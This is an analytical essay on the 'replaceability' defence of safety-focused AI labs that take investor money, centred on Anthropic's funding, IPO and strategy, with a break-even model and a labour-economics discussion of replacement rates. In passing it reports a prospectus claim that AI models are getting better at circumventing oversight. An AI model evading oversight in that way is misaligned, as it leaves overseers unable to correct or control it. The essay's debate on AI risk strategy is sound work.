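# The Replaceability Argument for Safety-Focused AI Labs That Take Investor Money

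## Safety-focused AI labs, their investors and the claim that someone else would build it

The replaceability argument defends risky work on the grounds that if one party declined to do it, less careful parties would do it instead. In artificial intelligence, the argument is most closely associated with Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports, citing former employees, that they did so mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly. The founders think advanced AI could go catastrophically wrong, but they build it anyway, with investors' money.

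In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, which in the United States requires a prospectus setting out the risks to buyers. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company's list of risks ran to nearly 70,000 words, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Meta's. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models were getting better at circumventing oversight. Lawyers write such lists partly to head off lawsuits, so a warning in a prospectus is weak evidence of what anyone believes, but Anthropic's managers had been giving the same warning for years without a lawyer's prompting. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, returned to it minutes before he rang the opening bell at the Nasdaq exchange. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO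 change that?* (2026) quotes him describing a "gigantic difference" between how AI will go with little attention to safety and how it will go with an obsession with it.

Anthropic warns that its product could be catastrophic, yet it builds the product and sells shares to fund the work. This looks like either hypocrisy or very unusual reasoning, and Anthropic says it is the latter.

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. A safety-focused lab is a frontier lab whose stated mission, whether or not the lab lives up to it, puts preventing harm from AI ahead of profit. Anthropic's legal duty is weaker than such a mission. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*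 (2026). Abstention means not doing frontier work at all, as opposed to doing it more slowly or more carefully.

### What frontier work costs

A frontier lab trains very large neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers instead of hand-written rules. Engineers train each network by running huge quantities of text and other data through it on specialised chips and adjusting the numbers. They then train it further to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones, test it, and sell access to it. Then they repeat the process on a larger scale.

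The bigger scale makes the business expensive. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic's fullest early account of its strategy, the founders recall noticing in the mid-2010s that the computation used to train the largest models was growing tenfold a year. In 2019 several of them worked out "scaling laws", which describe how models improve predictably as they get larger and train on more data. If capability follows computation so reliably, a lab can't stay at the frontier on last year's budget. Anthropic could still write in 2023 that training these systems cost far less than "big science" projects such as the Hubble Space Telescope, which it took as a sign of plenty of room for growth.

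Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as the year before, on revenue of $4.6 billion. *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) describes the leaked draft prospectus that contains these figures. The operating loss was $8.06 billion. The $42 billion loss reported in headlines included an accounting charge of about $34 billion for a rise in the estimated value of financing that could later turn into shares, as *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) explains. Anthropic's spending commitments are much larger than its spending so far. In the September draft, it expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, and about 80% of that sum either could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of usage. By the public filing in October, Mills put the computing commitments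 at $750 billion.

Even a generous gift would cover only a small part of these costs. Anthropic's first funding round, $124 million, would have covered about six days of its 2025 computing bill. Some of that computing served paying customers, so a lab that only did research could spend less, but it would still need billions a year to work with models of the same size.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close commentary on the public filing, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. He also notes that cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. On those figures, the company had used about $10 billion of outside money in five years, which a handful of very rich donors could conceivably have supplied. But donors could hardly back half a trillion dollars or more of promises to chip makers and cloud companies. By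 late 2026, then, customers were covering much of the running cost, and investors were paying mainly for the next, much larger round of construction.

### Where the money came from

Two of Anthropic's first backers, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, were already known as donors to AI safety. Anthropic (2021) announced its $124 million round in May of that year. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and the other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The company said it would spend the money on "computationally-intensive research".

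Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's second funding round, according to the company's announcement. FTX paid $500 million for non-voting shares. After FTX went bankrupt, its estate filed to sell most of the holding, then around 8% of the company, for $884 million. Blockworks found in the court documents that the largest buyer had ties to Mubadala, an investment fund of the Abu Dhabi government. Within a few years, a stake that Anthropic had sold to a philanthropically minded billionaire was passing to a sovereign fund, a trading firm and funds run by Fidelity, whose reasons for buying had no obvious connection to Anthropic's mission.

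Anthropic then raised much larger sums. Investors put in $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, and another $65 billion in May at $965 billion. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) priced its public offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion, the figure most news reports gave. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy 147 million more shares. Anthropic (2026) closed the offering two days later, bringing the total to $93.5 billion. The company received $91.6 billion, and existing shareholders who sold received the rest.

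Alongside the public sale, seven companies bought $26.0 billion of non-voting shares in a private placement: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. All seven supply chips, memory or cloud computing. Anthropic had committed to spend $111.1 billion on Google's services. These investors gain if Anthropic's shares rise, and several also gain whenever Anthropic decides to train a larger model.

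The other two well-known labs with safety in their founding story also took investor money. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, relied on venture capital until Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI began in 2015 as a donation-funded nonprofit and set up a profit-making arm in 2019 to take investment from Microsoft and others. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026).

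### The argument in its proponents' words

Why do it at all, if the technology is so dangerous? In the 2023 essay Anthropic answers mostly with a claim about research. Nobody knows how to train very powerful AI systems to behave well, the founders argue, and progress on that problem needs experiments on the most capable models. They give several reasons:

- The most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level.
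- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is "Constitutional AI", in which a model helps to supervise its own training against written principles.
- Researchers have to see how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models do turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

The founders acknowledge that safety-motivated work could itself speed up the release of dangerous technology, and they write that they "must make every effort" to avoid that. But they also say that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. They describe managing these two risks as a balancing act.

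That argument supports having access to frontier models but not quite building them, since a researcher could in principle study models that somebody else had built. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published later, in January 2026, to set out the character and values it wants its models to have, supplies the missing step. In it, Askell and Carlsmith grant that the company holds a "peculiar position", developing a technology it thinks may be among the most dangerous in history. They call this "a calculated bet", not a contradiction. If powerful AI is "coming regardless", they write, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

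Anthropic's argument depends mostly on the claim that powerful AI is coming "regardless" of what the company does. If that is true, its choice affects only who builds the AI and how. But if Anthropic's own work brings powerful AI closer, the company is partly betting on an outcome it helps to cause.

Askell and Carlsmith also say that commercial success is "central to our mission" because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. Near the end of the document, they concede that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure. They describe the strategy as a bet that taking part is better than abstaining, and add that the company takes "full responsibility" for its actions regardless. This matters because people who say that someone else would have done it are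 usually asking to be excused, and the company does not ask for that.

In a September 2026 essay quoted by NPR, Amodei wrote that not building the technology either "deprives humanity of benefits" or places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. Here the "someone else" is a hostile state rather than a careless competitor. If the sentence is about a single company, the two outcomes depend on opposite assumptions, since humanity loses the benefits only if nobody else builds the technology, and authoritarian powers can't win unless somebody does. Amodei may well have meant abstention by the democracies as a whole. The sentence is then consistent, but it has little bearing on whether Anthropic in particular needs to exist.

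These claims are usually made alongside another. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company has sought "a race to the top on safety", meaning that a careful competitor which also succeeds commercially will lead its rivals to adopt better safety practices. This is a separate argument because it relies on Anthropic changing what other labs do, which is taken as given in the replaceability argument.

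### Counterfactual impact

The replaceability argument rests on the idea of counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if an agent acts and what would have happened if it had not. The standard illustration comes from *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good with their careers. In it, a surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had turned the job down, someone else would probably have taken it and done many of the same operations, so by taking the job she saves fewer than 100 people.

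The number of lives the surgeon saves depends on the replacement rate, the share of an agent's work that others would do in the agent's absence, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If other surgeons would have performed 80 of her 100 operations, the replacement rate is 0.8 and she has saved 20 lives. More generally, an agent who does *N* units of work at a replacement rate *r* adds *N* × (1 − *r*), provided the substitutes would do the work equally well.

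In *Replaceability*, the blogger jefftk explains the mechanism with the example of a surgeon who is on course to save about 4,000 lives over her career but gets sick of the job and retires at 47. Her colleagues work somewhat more to keep the operating room staffed, the hospital hires a replacement, and other surgeons save the remaining 2,000 people. If she was better than the surgeons who took over, the patients lose the difference in skill.

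Replacement is not always close to complete. In the 2015 article, 80,000 Hours partly retracted its earlier view of replaceability and gave the idea less weight. It had come to think that when someone turns down a skilled job, the post often stays empty because there is no suitable substitute. The rate of replacement has to be determined case by case.

The surgeon example applies to a lab if we count risk added instead of lives saved. If rivals would have done most of a lab's work anyway, the lab has added much less risk than its output suggests, so the reasoning that reduces the surgeon's credit also reduces the lab's blame. But the cases differ in two ways. The surgeon example works even if her substitutes are exactly as good as she is, whereas a safety-focused lab has made things safer only if its substitutes would have been worse. Also, a hospital has a fixed number of operating theatres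 to staff, so adding one surgeon displaces another. The number of frontier labs isn't fixed, so a new one may take work from the others or may simply add to the total.

### Two charges

Critics of safety-focused labs make two accusations, often in the same breath, and they need different evidence.

One objection is that the lab does harm that its excuse does not cover. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. This is weak evidence of danger, since it is one man's report of what unnamed researchers believe. But it does show that some of the harshest critics come from the field that supplied most of Anthropic's early staff, and that they share the company's fears about the technology but don't accept those fears as a reason to build it.

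The other accusation is that investors' money has distorted the lab's judgement. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak complains that the founders never discuss incentives, whether their own, their funders' or their employees', although all of them would face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". He thought that if the founders meant to resist that pressure, they owed readers a long explanation of how. The complaint is mostly fair. The founders do say in an aside that their forecasts of rapid progress might be "biased by our work on AI development", but they don't mention money there.

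Matuschak describes a conflict of interest, a situation in which a secondary interest such as money could improperly influence judgement about a primary duty, whether or not it does. Any lab with shareholders and a safety mission has such a conflict. Institutional corruption is a stronger accusation. It means that an influence, often a legal one, has diverted an institution from its purpose or weakened its ability to pursue it, so a critic has to show that the influence had this effect.

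Either charge can be true without the other. A lab funded entirely by a disinterested donor could still hasten a disaster, and one valued at a trillion dollars could be making the same decisions as a careful charity. But the charges are connected, because much of what outsiders know about how quickly rivals would fill a gap, and how careless those rivals are, comes from people who work at the labs. If investors' money has biased those people's judgement, the estimates most likely to be wrong are the ones that support the lab carrying on.

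## The argument premise by premise

People who defend a safety-focused lab by citing its rivals may mean that abstaining would change nothing, because the rivals would build the same systems anyway. They may also mean that the lab does the work less harmfully than its replacement would, or that a lab at the frontier can influence the others. Defenders often switch between these claims, although each needs different evidence.

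### Three versions of the claim

The idea that abstaining changes nothing relies on the same subtraction as the surgeon example. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) applies it to Sophie, a graduate who could become an engineer at a petrochemical company. Such jobs are competitive, so someone else would take the post if she refused it. She would make other people worse off only if the company emitted more carbon dioxide with her than with her replacement.

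Subtracting the harm her replacement would do anyway removes an objection to Sophie taking the petrochemical job, but it doesn't give her a reason to take it. In MacAskill's example, her altruistic reason is that the job pays well and she would give much of her salary to good charities, which her replacement probably wouldn't.

If rivals would do everything Anthropic does, on the same schedule and with the same care, Anthropic's existence would do no harm. It would also do no good, since its safety research and advice to governments would have happened without it. Founders who believed this would have no safety reason to raise money, though they might still want the money or the excitement. Joe Carlsmith, who later co-wrote Claude's constitution, left the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy to join Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he writes that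 he thinks the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. He adds that there are also bad justifications of this form, such as "I want to be part of the action".

So a defender must argue that rivals would supply the dangerous part of the lab's work but not the protective part. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei puts it this way: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He calls progress in the technology "inexorable", but thinks people can still change the order in which things get built, what they are for and how companies release them.

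The argument requires a safety-focused lab to have enough influence to change how the industry behaves but too little to change how fast it moves. This is consistent, since a rival might copy a safety practice that is easy to adopt without changing its schedule. It could also be true, but it needs more support than calling AI development "inexorable".

The premise that a safety-focused lab does the work less harmfully rests on a comparison with its replacement, but the benefit depends on more than the difference in risk between them. In one online exchange, a defender imagined an Anthropic employee who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% if Anthropic is first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) and at 30% if another company is. A critic replied that the employee must also count the chance that Anthropic gets there first and that the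 other companies then refrain from building their own. The defender agreed that the net effect isn't just the difference between the two numbers. A lab with a one-in-ten chance of being first would reduce the risk by at most a tenth of that difference.

A careful lab can influence its rivals without being first. If it persuades them to test their models properly, it lowers the risk even if a rival wins. But this requires rivals that respond to persuasion, example or embarrassment, and the more reckless a defender of the argument makes them sound, the harder that is to believe.

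### The premises, and what fails without each

Put together, the case for taking part has five premises:

1. Others would do most of the lab's work if it abstained.
2. Those others would be less careful.
3. Taking part does not add more danger than it removes.
4. The lab stays careful under commercial pressure.
5. If the outcome is better with the lab than without it, taking part is permissible.

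If others would do only a little of the work without it, the lab is a new source of danger rather than a substitute for an existing one. A lab much safer than its rivals might still be worth having, but it would have to offset nearly all the danger it created, and it could no longer defend itself by saying that someone else would build the technology.

If other developers would be just as careful as the lab, taking their place doesn't improve safety, and the lab can justify its work only by its influence. If they would be more careful, each project the lab wins from them makes AI development less safe.

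The premise about added danger does not follow from the two before it, although it seems to and is therefore easy to skip. A lab can be more careful than all its rivals and still leave the world in more danger if it joins them without displacing any and gives them one more competitor to worry about.

Commercial pressure matters because it grows after the founders decide to enter. At that point the company is small and its investors are patient. The most dangerous decisions come years later, when the company has large commitments to meet and much more to lose by slowing down. If it has become less careful by then, the founders have added a competitor to the race and ended up running one of the companies they warned about. Carlsmith lists good things Anthropic might do, including supporting the right regulations and pauses, and switching to large amounts of automated safety research at the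 right moment. He is wary of any case for the company that relies on it doing such things even when they would seriously damage its business. That is a large concession from someone who was about to join, since several items on his list would be expensive when they mattered most.

The premise about permissibility is a moral principle, so no estimate of risk can establish it. Someone could accept that Anthropic makes catastrophe less likely and still think it is wrong to build the technology. The other four premises are about risk, and simple algebra shows how they are related.

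### The break-even condition

Suppose somebody will eventually build a decisive system, meaning the AI whose behaviour determines whether there is a catastrophe. The lab either enters the race or abstains. Six quantities then matter. The values in the table are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | Chance that this lab builds the decisive system, if it enters | 0.25 |
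| *qR* | Risk of catastrophe if a rival builds it | 0.20 |
| *qL* | Risk of catastrophe if this lab builds it | 0.16 |
| *b* | Risk that the lab's influence removes from a rival's system | 0.01 |
| *k* | Risk that the lab's work would add by speeding up the race, if rivals would have done none of that work | 0.05 |
| *r* | Replacement rate | varies |

The speed term *k* covers the added danger of getting to the same place sooner. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of competing labs, includes one way this danger could arise. Safety researchers learn over time, so a faster race reaches each level of capability with less knowledge of how to control it. In the model's baseline, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay also has a downside, because people spend longer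 living with whatever risky systems already exist. Under different assumptions about safety research, slowing down could make things worse, and *k* would then be negative.

If the lab abstains, a rival builds the decisive system and the risk is *qR*.

If the lab enters, there are two ways things can go. With probability *s* the lab builds the system, and the risk is *qL*. With probability 1 − *s* a rival builds it, but the lab's influence has made the rival a bit safer, so the risk is *qR* − *b*. In both cases the lab has also sped things up. Rivals would have done a share *r* of its work anyway, so only the remaining 1 − *r* counts against it, which adds (1 − *r*) × *k*. The total risk with the lab in the race is:

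*s* × *qL* + (1 − *s*) × (*qR* − *b*) + (1 − *r*) × *k*

Entering lowers the risk if this total is less than *qR*. Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

***s* × (*qR* − *qL*) + (1 − *s*) × *b* > (1 − *r*) × *k***

The left side is the benefit of the lab's extra care, weighted by the chance that the lab builds the system that matters, plus the benefit of its influence on rivals, weighted by the chance that one of them builds it. The right side is the danger from the part of the lab's work that nobody else would have done.

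The condition also shows why "abstaining changes nothing" can't justify entry by itself. If that claim is wholly true, then *r* is 1, *qL* equals *qR* and *b* is 0. Both sides of the condition are then zero, so the lab has no reason to enter or to stay out. Perfect replacement of the dangerous work greatly strengthens the lab's case, because any benefit at all is then enough to justify entry, but the argument has to establish that benefit separately.

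For simplicity, the condition assumes that someone builds the decisive system whatever this lab does, so *k* has to include any chance that abstaining would prevent the system from being built at all. The condition also leaves out the ordinary benefits of AI, such as new medicines. Carlsmith does not think those benefits currently justify the risk of developing superintelligence, so leaving them out is fair to his version of the argument. Someone who expected AI to cure most diseases within a decade would want to add a term for them.

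### A worked example

With the invented values, the lab's extra care is worth 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, and its influence is worth 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0075. The left side is therefore 0.0175. The right side is 0.05 × (1 − *r*), and the two are equal when *r* is 0.65.

If rivals would have done 80% of the lab's work, the added danger is 0.01, and entering lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 19.25%. If they would have done only half, the added danger is 0.025, and entering raises the risk to 20.75%. So two people who agree about everything else can disagree about whether the company should exist because one puts the replacement rate at 0.8 and the other at 0.5. Nobody can observe the rate directly, and probably nobody can be confident of it to within 0.3.

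Changing the other assumptions moves the break-even point around:

| Change to the example | Left side | Break-even *r* |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.0175 | 0.65 |
| The lab has no influence on rivals (*b* = 0) | 0.0100 | 0.80 |
| The lab is no more careful than rivals (*qL* = 0.20) | 0.0075 | 0.85 |
| The lab is twice as likely to build the decisive system (*s* = 0.50) | 0.0250 | 0.50 |
| The same, but its work also speeds up the race twice as much (*s* = 0.50, *k* = 0.10) | 0.0250 | 0.75 |

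The row in which the lab is no more careful than its rivals also applies if commercial pressure erodes the lab's standards after it enters. At a replacement rate of 0.8, the lab was right to enter given the values it started with, but it has since become harmful, even though what its rivals would do hasn't changed.

The last two rows bear on Anthropic's view that commercial success is central to its mission. Growth helps if its only effect is to raise the lab's chance of building the decisive system. But a lab gets ahead largely by doing more frontier research, which also speeds up the race. In the example, a lab that doubles both *s* and *k* needs a higher replacement rate than it did when it was small. At a rate of 0.8, it still lowers the risk by half a percentage point, compared with three quarters of a point for the smaller lab.

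One critic of Anthropic made a similar judgement in rough numbers, after someone in an online discussion asked people to score AI companies by their influence on the future per dollar spent. The critic guessed that Anthropic scores −75 if an average company scores −100, because a superintelligent AI would be slightly less likely to kill everyone under Anthropic's control than under anyone else's, but the company still makes things worse overall by adding to the competition. The critic also gave a substantial chance, though below one half, that Anthropic has the worst consequences of any of the companies. Its safety work might reassure people without being good enough to protect them, and so discourage governments from regulating, which would make *b* negative in the notation above.

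The critic offered these scores as personal guesses. They are still useful because they separate "less harmful than its rivals" from "good to have", which people arguing about Anthropic often confuse. Their implications depend on whether they already account for the rival spending that Anthropic displaces. If they don't, the company breaks even when each of its dollars displaces 75 cents of an average rival's spending. If they do, −75 is the net effect of an Anthropic dollar, and no replacement rate can offset that harm.

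### What the staff would do otherwise

So far the example assumes that people who abstain do nothing else. Anthropic's founders were experienced AI researchers who cared a great deal about safety, and they would presumably have found another way to work on it. Carlsmith points out in a footnote that anyone imagining the world without Anthropic has to imagine what all of its current staff might be doing instead. He also notes that the company has gathered so many safety-minded people in one place that simply deleting it from the current landscape, which also removes those people, may mislead.

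Suppose that if the lab abstained, its staff would work elsewhere and cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Abstaining then leaves a risk of 19%, not 20%. At a replacement rate of 0.8, entering still leaves a risk of 19.25%, so the lab should now stay out rather than enter. The break-even replacement rate rises from 0.65 to 0.85.

The 0.01 is as invented as the other numbers and needs the same scrutiny. Jobs in outside safety research are competitive too, so by MacAskill's reasoning some of the founders' work there would have happened without them. The figure should count only what they would add beyond that. But a defender of the lab can't reasonably set it at zero, because people talented enough to make a frontier lab safer than its competitors are probably talented enough to do some good outside one.

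If abstaining means doing something else, "enter or abstain" is a choice between entering and the best of several alternatives, some of which involve entering in a different way.

### Other options

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) criticises the same narrowing of choices in arguments that countries should race. Supporters of a race see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly although both would be better off if neither did. In the paper's illustration, two powers get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing therefore scores higher whatever the opponent does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and note that each side's conduct affects what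 the other does. They would rather change the opponent's choice, through cooperation and perhaps deterrence, than take it as given.

A company has fewer tools than a government because it can't sign treaties or threaten sanctions, and it may be unable to influence some of its rivals. Carlsmith considers the argument that Anthropic should follow the policy it would want every participant in the race to follow, which would mean stopping. He answers that some developers appear determined to continue whatever anyone else does, so their decisions aren't linked to Anthropic's in the way the argument requires. This is a fair reply to the demand that Anthropic shut down immediately, but it doesn't show that building frontier models is the best use of the company's people, who have at least four other options.

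**Outside safety research.** The staff could study the safety of models that other companies build and publish their findings. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic itself might one day need to leave the race and turn to advocacy or to publishing alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). But Anthropic's founders argued in 2023 that much of this work requires the most capable models, and outsiders can experiment on those only as far as the owners let them. The option is therefore more useful if labs open their models to independent researchers, and a would-be founder could try to persuade them to do so.

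**Staying behind the frontier.** A lab can train large models without trying to train the best ones. In *Is Claude "more aligned" than Llama?*, a set of forum replies, Michael Dickens says Anthropic seems to care more about AI risk than any other AI company, but he still thinks it should not push the frontier of capabilities, even given the trade-off it faces. He was responding to a milder proposal that the company should justify each advance in capabilities with substantial progress in other areas.

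In the break-even condition, a lab that stays a step behind gives up most of *s* but also removes much of *k*. It still has reasonably capable models to study, and perhaps some influence. Anthropic seems to have leaned this way early on. Carlsmith believes it took costly steps to avoid pushing the frontier, and says there is some evidence that early investors thought it had committed to this. He treats the company's reluctance as genuine but open to being overridden, and its present policy is different. The option is financially weak because a lab that deliberately sells the second-best model has to find customers who don't mind, or donors who will make up the lost revenue.

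**Campaigning for binding rules.** Gan uses a model of three labs to compare one lab's restraint with a rule that covers all of them. When each lab puts half of its computing into making AI models more capable, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab nearly stops this research, the other two cut their share from 50% to 35% because they have less to fear from a rival, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If a common rule slows all three labs, it falls to about 4%.

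The starting figure of 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan doesn't offer it as an estimate. The gap between the two policies is more informative than the levels, though it also depends on the model's assumptions. In particular, rivals competing for a different prize might not ease off. The result supports the complaint that a lab that stops alone achieves much less than a rule would. It also suggests that helping to bring about a rule could achieve far more than anything a lab does by itself, if there is a realistic chance of success.

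Voluntary agreements don't necessarily slow the race between labs. In September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers, including Anthropic, signed a White House accord on superintelligence that provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't restrict how fast anyone develops AI. Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race in the model, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

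A company can campaign and compete at the same time, so this option doesn't require abstention, but it matters which policies the company campaigns for. In a 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that many safety advocates, Anthropic included, had so far concentrated on policies that keep options open and prepare for a fast reaction later, because policymakers were hard to convince while AI still looked like an ordinary technology. Those policies may well have been the most anyone could get at the time. But they don't slow any lab down, so a lab that asks for nothing more can't count the benefits of a common rule in its favour.

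**Entering with a stated exit condition.** A lab can join the race and say in advance what would make it stop. A common form is the pause commitment, in which a lab promises to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fall short. Another is the "assist clause" in OpenAI's 2018 charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first.

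These promises are simplest under competition law when they bind only the company making them. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a bare promise to stop competing may count as one company acting alone, and so lack the agreement between competitors that an antitrust case would need. A scheme in which several labs promise to pause whenever a shared auditor reports that another developer's model has failed its tests carries more legal risk, because it looks more like competitors jointly restricting output. The paper argues that labs could still defend such a scheme if the auditor were independent and the tests objective.

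An exit condition is attractive because the founders don't have to know at the start whether the replacement rate *r* is 0.5 or 0.8, provided they leave if the evidence turns against them. But if they leave late, rivals still keep whatever they have learned from the lab's research, and the investors it attracted to the industry may move their money to a competitor.

The lab also has to keep its promise when doing so is expensive. Carlsmith wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out when it should, "despite all the commercial and institutional momentum to the contrary". The company has already amended its core safety principle as competition grew. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, responded that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, according to AI Now Institute's *AI company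 Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Khlaaf had thought Anthropic's policies inadequate from the start, so she was unlikely to read the change charitably. But even on a charitable reading, a condition offers little protection against competitive pressure if the lab can rewrite it when that pressure grows. A founder who wanted to make a credible promise to exit would give an outsider the power to enforce it.

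## How much of an absent lab's work others would do

Whether a frontier lab passes the break-even condition depends heavily on the replacement rate, the share of its work that rivals would do if it were absent. In most markets, when a supplier leaves, the price goes up, which attracts some new supply and puts off some buyers, so the new supply fills only part of the gap. Defenders of AI labs, however, tend to talk as if rivals would do all of an absent lab's work, and some critics talk as if rivals would do none.

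### Supply and demand

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, worked through the question in 2013 for people choosing a career. Anyone who takes a job adds one person to the supply of willing workers, which lowers wages very slightly, and employers hire slightly more people at the lower wage. The total amount of work goes up, though by less than one person's worth. The naive view he was correcting, that somebody else would take the job anyway and so only the salary matters, therefore goes too far.

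How much less depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the amount on offer rises when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the amount that buyers want falls. (Economists usually write it as a negative number, but only its size matters here.)

Suppose 1,000 people do a certain kind of research and ten of them (1%) quit on principle. Suppose also that a 1% pay rise draws in enough researchers from other fields to add 2% to the workforce, and leads employers to cut 1% of their posts. Employers are now short of people, so they raise pay. A 1% rise would close a gap of 3% of the workforce, so a rise of a third of 1% is enough to close this one. Newcomers fill 6.7 of the ten places, employers cut the other 3.3, and the replacement rate is 0.67.

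The same steps work for any numbers. Write *eS* for the elasticity of supply and *eD* for the elasticity of demand. A gap of *x*% raises the price by *x* / (*eS* + *eD*) per cent. Other suppliers respond with *eS* times that amount, and dividing by *x* gives the share they replace:

***r* = *eS* / (*eS* + *eD*)**

If the two elasticities are equal, others replace half of what is missing. They replace all of it only if buyers would buy the same amount at any price (*eD* = 0) or if others can supply unlimited amounts at the current price.

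80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* applies this reasoning to particular occupations, and its estimates range from no replacement to full replacement. The middle column below gives the number of extra jobs created when one more person joins the field. The replacement rate is one minus that number.

| Kind of work | Extra jobs per entrant | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|
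| Fixed number of places, such as medical school | About 0 | About 1 |
| Transferable skills, such as banking or consultancy | Under 0.5 | Over 0.5 |
| Supply and demand equally elastic | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Workers strongly attached to the field, such as charity staff | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Very specialised posts | Close to 1 | Close to 0 |

80,000 Hours argues that supply and demand curves apply even to one person's decision. If a thousand extra workers would change how many people an industry employs, one worker has a thousandth of that effect on average. An engineer who turns down a frontier lab will probably change nothing, but occasionally such a refusal will make a team drop a project.

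Christiano then considered the person who would otherwise have had the job. That person takes a different job and displaces somebody else, and so on through the economy. Christiano wasn't sure what the overall effect would be. Similarly, the engineers, chips and money an absent lab doesn't use would go elsewhere, some to other frontier labs and some to work unrelated to AI. Only what goes to the other labs would replace the absent lab's contribution.

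### Firms that hire everyone qualified

*Replaceability arguments are overblown* (Kuhn) objects that some employers have no fixed number of posts to fill. Kuhn's example is Jane Street, a trading firm that hires as many qualified people as it can find. When one more person joins, nobody else loses a place, and without her the firm would have been smaller. In the formula, demand is infinitely elastic and the replacement rate is zero. Kuhn thinks such hiring is common where technical talent is very scarce and profits are high enough for firms to get away with inefficiency, although he admits his evidence is anecdotal.

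In a comment on the article, Christiano asks how a firm that hires every qualified applicant decides who is qualified. If many able people enter finance, less profitable work is left for the next one, so firms gradually raise their standards, and they lower them if people leave. Over time, such a firm can therefore behave much as the supply-and-demand model predicts.

That is a good reply for a field as large as finance. It works less well for frontier AI in 2021, when very few people had trained a large language model. A lab that lowered its standards would often have hired people who couldn't do the work at all, at least for the first year or two.

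Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, also replied to Kuhn. He estimated that one extra worker in an ordinary labour market adds between 0.2 and 0.8 jobs, which puts the replacement rate in the same range. He insisted that 80,000 Hours had never told people that being replaceable means they do no net harm in a harmful career.

80,000 Hours was more candid about this in its 2015 retraction. It admitted that it had occasionally suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and that it had used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. The mistake was to treat an impact that is smaller than it looks as negligible. If others would have done half of a large harm, the other half is still large. Besides the posts that stay empty, 80,000 Hours gives other reasons to expect that a person's impact is substantial. The person who gets an offer is usually the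 best candidate, and employers often say that the next best is much worse. Whoever would have taken the job also goes on to do something else, which has its own effects. 80,000 Hours apologised, partly because it feared that the simple version of the argument had put people off useful jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

A safety-minded engineer considering a job at a frontier lab has to apply these points to all of her work there, not just the safety work. If she is much better than the next candidate, she will do more for the lab's safety than her replacement would, but she will also do more to make its models more capable if that is part of her job.

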